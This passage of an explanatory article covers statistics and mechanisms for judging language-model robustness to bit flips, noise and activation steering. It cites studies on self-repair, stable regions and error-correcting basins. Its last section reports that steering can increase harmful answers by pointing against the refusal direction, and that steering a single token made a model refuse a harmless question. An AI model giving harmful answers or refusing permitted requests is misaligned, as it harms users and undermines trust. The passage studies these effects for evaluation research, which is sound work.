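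The interval must be wider still if questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating all questions as independent. Suppose the team's 1,000 questions were 250 questions, each asked in four wordings, and the answers to all four always flipped together. The standard error would double to 2.0 points, and the interval would run from −5.9 to +1.9.

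Resampling, also called bootstrapping, can take such groups into account. The software draws a new test of the same size from the original questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It must draw whole groups and keep each question's clean and perturbed answers together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six wordings of most questions, so it resamples questions rather than wordings.

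The same method gives intervals for ratios. For the team's ungrouped test, the interval is about 95.1% to 99.9% for retention and about 92.9% to 99.9% for chance-corrected retention.

### Twenty random seeds

Each load flips different bits, so the team can't judge the memory from a single load. They load the model 20 times, with a different random seed each time. The model scores 78% on 19 loads and 30% on one.

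The median is 78%, a retention of 97.5%, and it would be the same even if nine of the 20 loads had collapsed. The mean is 75.6%, a retention of 94.5%. The one bad load accounts for 2.5 of the 4.4 points lost on average. Neither the median nor the mean describes what a customer would experience, which is either a slightly worse model or a useless one.

To find the uncertainty of the mean, the software must resample both questions and seeds. In each round, it draws 20 seeds and 1,000 questions, then calculates the mean change using the same questions for every seed and for the clean run. The table compares this method with three shortcuts. Its figures are calculated assuming that the 19 ordinary loads flip the same questions and that the collapsed model's answers are unrelated to the clean model's.

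| What the software resamples | 95% interval for the mean change |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 answers, as if independent | −4.9 to −3.9 |
| Questions only | −6.3 to −2.5 |
| Seeds only | −9.2 to −2.0 |
| Questions and seeds | −10.1 to −0.5 |

Judging by the first row alone, the average loss would certainly exceed three points, but the interval in the last row includes smaller losses. More questions would not settle this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds. The last interval is also rough, because about a third of the rounds leave out the bad load. One collapse in 20 loads is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the team needs many more loads to estimate how often customers would get a useless model.

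Variation between seeds isn't enough by itself to measure the uncertainty in a score either. The 19 ordinary loads all score 78%, so their spread is zero, but a new set of questions could still change their score by a point or two. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes evaluations that repeat runs on the same questions and report only the spread between them.

If the model picks its tokens at random, averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces the noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming questions, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

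### Several strengths

The team also wants to compare five voltages, since a lower voltage saves more power but flips more bits. If none of them affected accuracy, five independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant loss. Tests on the same questions aren't independent, so the true chance is probably lower, but the threshold still needs a correction.

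Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.029, 0.038 and 0.30. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Two losses remain significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings. It compares the p-values, in the same order, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the largest that is within its threshold, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. Four losses remain significant. Shewale and colleagues applied this method to 66 McNemar tests. Of the 41 results with p-values below 0.05, 33 remained significant, but these included none of the four for the four-billion-weight Qwen model.

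When the team searches for the lowest safe voltage, the risk is instead that it passes a voltage that does too much damage. The team can control this risk by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts at the highest voltage and works down, testing each against the three-point tolerance, and stops at the first that fails. No further correction is needed, but the team can't claim anything about lower voltages, even if one of them scores well.

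To compare many models or settings, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores. With only two models, this approach gives the same result as Miller's paired method.

### What to report for each claim

Any report should give the number of questions and groups, the clean and perturbed accuracies, the losses and gains, the paired interval, and the location and strength of the perturbation. Which other scores to report depends on the claim. The last column applies each claim to the fictional numbers, as if they had come from the kind of perturbation the claim is about.

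| Claim | Scores to report | Evidence that supports it | The fictional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed model can replace the original | Flips, rerun floor, output length | Flips and accuracy loss within limits set in advance | 10% flips against a floor of 2%; accuracy undecided |
| The model tolerates hardware faults | Right answers lost, collapse rate, score for every seed, fault rate | Losses and collapses both rare enough, including their uncertainty | 7.5% of right answers lost in an ordinary load; one load in 20 collapsed |
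| A steering strength is usable | Change in behaviour, change in each protected ability, broken answers | A clear change in behaviour, and every ability within its budget on new questions | Three-point budget not met; behaviour not measured |
| The perturbed model can still do the experiment's task | Accuracy on easy control questions at every strength | Accuracy above the required level, such as 95% | No evidence, because the clean model scores only 80% |

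### Signs of an artefact

Some results should send the researcher back to the set-up before any interpretation:

- The perturbed run changes no answers, or fewer than a rerun of the clean model. The software may not have applied the perturbation.
- Two clean runs differ by more than noise can explain, or a perturbation known to do harm leaves the score unchanged.
- The clean score is close to guessing, or far below what others report for the same model.
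- The damaged model chooses one letter much more often than the clean model does, and its accuracy is close to that letter's share of the correct answers.
- The loss mostly disappears with a more lenient parser or another engine. A 4-bit version of Llama 70B fell from 57% to 18% in the tests by Kübler and colleagues, with a p-value of practically zero. They suspect a bug in the engine, because the loss was much milder in another one.
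- Retention is high on published questions but much lower on versions with changed numbers.
- One seed or one small group of questions accounts for most of the change.
- A loss or gain appears at one strength but not at the strengths just above and below it.
- The tolerance lies just beyond the end of the interval, and the researchers give no reason for choosing it.

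## What retained accuracy shows about a model

If a model keeps 98% of its accuracy under noise, there are at least five possible explanations, even when the retention score has a narrow interval. Each makes a prediction that a further experiment can test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation missed the computation that the task uses | The score falls when an equally strong perturbation hits another layer, token or direction | Move the perturbation, or replace the activation with one from a different question |
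| The answers had wide margins | Output probabilities change, but only close calls flip | Compare questions with similar clean margins |
| Normalization or later layers shrank the disturbance | The activations return towards their clean values from layer to layer | Track the difference, hold normalization at its clean values, or perturb closer to the output |
| Other components took over | Later components contribute more to the answer than in the clean run | Disable the suspected backup, alone and together with the damaged part |
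| The model corrected its own text | A bad start, then a restart | Score the first attempt separately, or allow only a one-token answer |

More than one explanation can hold for the same model, and the mix can differ from question to question.

### Perturbations that miss the task

A model that keeps its accuracy under strong random noise may have received very little of that noise along the directions that carry the answer. Random noise spreads over all directions, so in a vector of 4,096 numbers, its typical push along any one direction is 1/64 of the noise's total length (1/√4,096). A steering vector of the same length puts its whole length into one direction.

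Retained accuracy also depends on which layer is disturbed. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They report that the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-ranked next tokens, but that deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. A researcher who perturbed only one layer would therefore call such models robust or fragile depending on whether it was a middle layer or the first.

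Lad and colleagues suggested that models work in four stages: they combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, build features, turn these into predictions, and sharpen the final choice. That would explain why the first layer is so sensitive, but the number of stages isn't settled. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds three phases in eight models.

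The 72 to 95% figure is a per-token measure, so it is a poor guide to long answers, where errors have many more chances to occur. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) measured damage on two multiple-choice tests because models with deleted or inserted layers scored zero on GSM8K and on the programming test HumanEval. That was sensible for finding the most important layers, but the multiple-choice scores alone do not show that the models had lost two other abilities.

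A researcher can check whether a perturbation missed its target by changing both its location and its content. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces a small model's residual stream at the second occurrence of a name, using either the activation from a matched prompt with a different name or a random vector of the same length. It also repeats the different-name replacement in each quarter of the model's 12 layers. If neither replacement changed the answer at any depth, the model probably wouldn't need that token. If only the different name changed it, later layers would be using the name stored there, and the model's tolerance of random vectors would be a poor guide to its tolerance of misleading content.

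### Wide margins

Two models can react to noise in the same way and still get different scores. Suppose the noise flips 20% of the correct answers with narrow margins and 1% of those with wide margins, in both models. If 10% of model X's correct answers and 50% of model Y's have narrow margins, X loses 2.9% of its correct answers and Y loses 10.5%. Comparing only questions with similar margins would show that the two models tolerate the noise equally well.

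Wide margins benefit anyone whose questions resemble the test. But model X's advantage may disappear on harder questions, where its margins are narrower.

The output probabilities help to show whether a model kept its accuracy because its top answers led by wide margins or because the disturbance shrank on its way through the model. With wide margins, the probabilities change noticeably while the top answer stays the same, whereas a disturbance that shrank hardly changes them, even when the top two answers were nearly tied.

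### What normalization can and can't repair

The normalization step before most calculations removes a change in a vector's length, but it can't separate noise from content. If the noise is half as long as the original vector, that ratio stays the same after normalization, because the step divides both by the same number.

Normalization can also make damage look smaller than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads by replacing their output with output from unrelated text. They focused on the tokens where a head had contributed most to the correct prediction. Removing its contribution usually made the residual stream shorter, so the last normalization step amplified everything that remained. Let S and S′ be the divisors before and after the removal, s the original score of the correct token, and d the head's direct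 contribution to it. If the replacement contributes nothing:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × s − (S/S′) × d

With s = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the correct token's score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head contributed 0.5, so the last normalization step seems to have repaired more than half of the loss. This repair cannot correct any answers, because the step multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

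Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Holding the divisor at its clean value removes this effect. They also advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, which changes the length of the stream the most.

### Regions where small changes have little effect

Training produces stable regions, where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* gradually moved activations from one prompt's values to another's, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In untrained models, the output changed almost evenly. As training went on, the change became concentrated in a sharp jump between two flat stretches, and the jump was sharper in larger models. The untrained models also had normalization, so normalization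 alone can't explain the flat stretches.

In another control, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds flat regions around the activations that a model computes from real text, but not around random points drawn from a similar distribution.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that these regions exist. The 2024 study had named Gemma as an exception, but *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* used a different method and measured flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. It also found that the models were slightly more sensitive to directions that stand for one concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two. By its fitted formula, a disturbance along an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to leave the flat region. This difference didn't appear for random directions. The result fits a theory that models suppress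 random interference and let meaningful signals through, although the paper notes that the flatness may have another cause.

If later layers shrink a disturbance, it should shrink more when more layers follow it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found this pattern in *Activation plateaus*. The bit-flip results for Phi fit it too, since faults in the last three layers did the most harm.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified a possible mechanism in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, even without any perturbation. When the team doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, though this response began to weaken beyond doubling. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. This can't be the only mechanism,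 because GPT-2 has flat regions but doesn't show the pattern.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the space between the flat regions. They rotated activations in small steps and measured how much each step changed the result several layers later. Activations from real text lay in separate basins, where later layers bring nearby activations closer together. Barriers, where small differences grow, separated the basins. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. The researchers call this work largely exploratory.

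These barriers could explain why accuracy often holds steady under weak noise and then drops abruptly. Later layers move an activation back towards its original state unless noise has pushed it past a barrier, in which case they move it towards a different state. The mechanism that protects an answer from weak noise could therefore make a wrong answer stable under strong noise.

To test whether the basins affect behaviour, Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the model's next token was still clearly not Chinese 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than the maps alone.

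### Components that take over

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a model with seven billion weights and found that a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer than before. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

One study compared two measures on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect of disabling a component is the change in the answer's score when every other component keeps its clean output. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. If an attention head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later layers have made up 0.3. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout,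 which an earlier hypothesis had proposed as the cause.

Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation, called self-repair, when they disabled single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, disabling a head even improved the prediction. Average accuracy can therefore stay high even if the model did not compensate at all on some questions.

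Some of this compensation comes from weaker suppression rather than from backups. McGrath and colleagues found that some late feedforward layers lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes that answer. Suppose part A adds 1 to the correct answer's score. Disabling A lowers the score by only 0.3 whether part B is a backup that starts adding 0.7 or a suppressor that stops subtracting 0.7.

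| Score of the correct answer | Both working | A disabled | B disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B is a suppressor | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Disabling A lowers the score by 0.3 whether B is a backup or a suppressor. Disabling B alone distinguishes the two cases, because the score stays the same if B is a backup and rises if it is a suppressor. In a real model, a third component might make up for the loss of both, and each extra removal takes the activations further from those that occurred in training. The researcher therefore also needs to disable random later components with equally large outputs.

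A part can be important even if disabling it barely lowers accuracy, because another part may act as its backup. After one hardware fault, a model that depends on a backup may fail if the next fault hits that backup.

It is unclear why models have such backups, since nobody disables their layers in normal use. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes added something similar itself, mostly in the earlier layers. Self-repair could therefore be a side effect of how layers normally adjust to each other. Rushing and Nanda had also suspected that self-repair was a side effect.

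### Corrections in the text

Models can't correct themselves in writing when they answer with a single letter, so self-correction can't explain high retention on those answers. It probably explains little of the retention on longer answers either, since McKenzie and colleagues found that models rarely recovered from steering this way without special prompting or training.

McKenzie and colleagues' experiment with 26 features linked to recovery shows how to separate this explanation from repair inside the layers. When they switched the features off, the model restarted less often, but they report that its first attempts scored 27.4, about the same as with the features on. If the features had also helped repair activations before the model wrote anything, the first attempts should have got worse.

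### From one perturbation to another

If a model tolerates one perturbation, that is weak evidence that it will tolerate another. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbations along the most sensitive directions changed the output up to about 70 times as much as those along the least sensitive ones. A model could therefore withstand random noise but fail under a much shorter steering vector.

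Model rankings don't reliably stay the same from one kind of disturbance to another. Across Fornasiere and colleagues' eight models, the rank correlation between noise and dropout limits is only about 0.4. The true correlation could be much higher or lower, because there are so few models and the noise limits depend on the size of the activations. Even two edits with the same aim can differ in their effects on one model. Merullo and colleagues' two edits against memorization damaged different tasks.

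Wang and Bagci studied several kinds of random damage to eight models and concluded that abilities fail in a shared order. If so, a test with one kind of random damage might predict which tasks fail first under another kind, though not how much damage the model can take. The disagreement between the two memory edits suggests that this order doesn't extend to targeted changes.

Studies often apply two kinds of damage to the same models without comparing the results. Chen and colleagues, for example, added noise to see how sensitive memorized text was and disabled attention heads to find which ones it depended on. A comparison would test the same models on the same questions under noise, quantization, bit flips and steering, with the strength of each set to cause the same average loss. If the same answers changed every time, narrow margins would be the likely reason. If each perturbation changed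 different answers despite similar margins, the perturbations would be damaging different computations.

### From internal robustness to unusual prompts

A model that tolerates internal noise may still fail on typing errors, rare languages or prompts designed to mislead it. The internal test disturbs the activations that ordinary prompts produce. An unusual prompt can put the model in a different stable region, where it gives a wrong answer that small disturbances don't change.

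Making a model misbehave by steering it also doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered activations almost surely differ from those any prompt can produce. A model's vocabulary and text length are limited, so there are finitely many prompts, and they produce finitely many activation vectors at any layer. Steering moves an activation to a new point in a continuous space, and the probability that this point coincides exactly with one of those vectors is zero.

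The proof also covers steering vectors computed from the model's own activations. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

But the proof concerns exact matches, so it also applies to a vector too short to change any answer. In a stable region, many activations lead to nearly the same output, so a prompt could produce the steered behaviour without reproducing the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three models by trying to reconstruct prompts from the steered activations and by putting many examples in front of the original prompt. Neither method reproduced the steered activations. This shows that such prompts are hard to find with these methods, but it doesn't justify the paper's broader claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour.

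Researchers should test robustness to internal changes and robustness to changes in the prompt separately, whether or not the two are related. To see whether they are, a researcher could give a model the same questions once with internal noise and once with unusual wording, then check whether the same ones fail both times among questions with similar margins.

### From kept abilities to kept safety behaviour

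Exam questions rarely call for a refusal, so a model can keep its exam score while its response to harmful requests changes. Li and colleagues found little change in MMLU scores for three of their Qwen models. When they tested harmful requests, steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness, changed how often the models gave harmful answers. Some traits made such answers more common and others made them rarer.

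Much of a steering vector's effect on safety depended on how the vector lined up with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed against this direction tended to make harmful answers more common. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the vector along the refusal direction, the effect on safety shrank. So a steering vector can change little of what an exam measures and still affect the mechanism behind refusals.

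A very brief disturbance can also change a model's safety behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer. The model refused to answer, and its activations mostly stayed in the basin associated with refusals for the rest of the reply. This is a single illustrated case, but it shows that a disturbance can affect the rest of an answer after the steering stops.

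Counting refusals isn't enough to measure such changes, because a disturbed model may stop refusing without doing what the user asked, as Ouro-1.4B often did under noise. A safety test therefore needs to apply the same perturbation as the ability test to both harmful and harmless requests, and to count refusals, harmful answers, harmless misreadings and broken text separately.
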